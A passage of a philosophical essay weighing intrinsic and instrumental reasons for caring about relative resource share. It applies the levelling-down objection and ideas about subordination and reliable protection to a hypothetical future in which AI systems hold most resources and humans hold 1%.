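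The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin replied that the objection relies on the slogan that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. He thinks this may be false, because criminals getting the punishment they deserve could be good even if nobody benefits. An article on Mises Wire answers that rejecting the slogan does not show why equality would be good, or why a world where everyone is blind would be better in any respect than one where some people can see.

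Someone who values her own standing has a simpler reply, because she can accept the slogan. If being far behind is bad for her, levelling down benefits her, and the question is how much that benefit should count. Suppose a percentage point is worth 1.24 units to her, as in the earlier calculation. Destroying all 19,800 units that the AI systems hold would raise her side's share from 1% to 100%, which is worth about 122 units to her. An impartial person would reject this trade unless the AI systems' losses count for almost nothing.

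The instrumental view can also support levelling down. Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* quotes Brighouse and Swift's argument that growth cannot gradually improve the position of those who have less of a purely positional good, and that the only way to raise the value of their holdings is to take some away from those with more. Freiman replies that positional goods do not give a robust reason for levelling down. For instance, if a country made its best medical schools worse, graduates of other schools might get better jobs, but everyone would have worse doctors. Similarly, destroying AI systems' resources might make humans safer but also deprive them of medicine those systems would have invented.

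The other common objection to the intrinsic view is that it is just envy. Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that other people's spending often causes large economic costs as well as bad feelings. If rich families bid up the price of houses near good schools, for example, a poorer family may have to send its children to a worse one. Frank thinks these costs meet John Stuart Mill's test for when society may restrict what a person does, because they harm others, and he proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges. This is a good answer to the charge of envy, but it defends concern for position as instrumental, since the family minds the worse school rather than its own lower standing.

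Perhaps a better defence of the intrinsic view is that some people object to being subordinate rather than to having less. They might not want to live as dependants of a superior power, even if it treated them well and never harmed them. They could be satisfied with equal standing as citizens, which is why some philosophers distinguish equal standing from equal holdings. But if humans could have equal standing with 1% of all resources, the objection to being subordinate would not be a reason to want a larger share.

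The usual objection to the instrumental view is that it gives no reason to care about relative share once protection is reliable. Its defenders should accept this. It is arguably an advantage, because others can then satisfy someone with absolute values by reliably guaranteeing her protection, without making themselves poorer.

But protection has to be extremely reliable to last. If a guarantee has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 90%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 37%. Legal protection also depends on who can enforce the law, so a person may need a larger share to make the guarantee believable.
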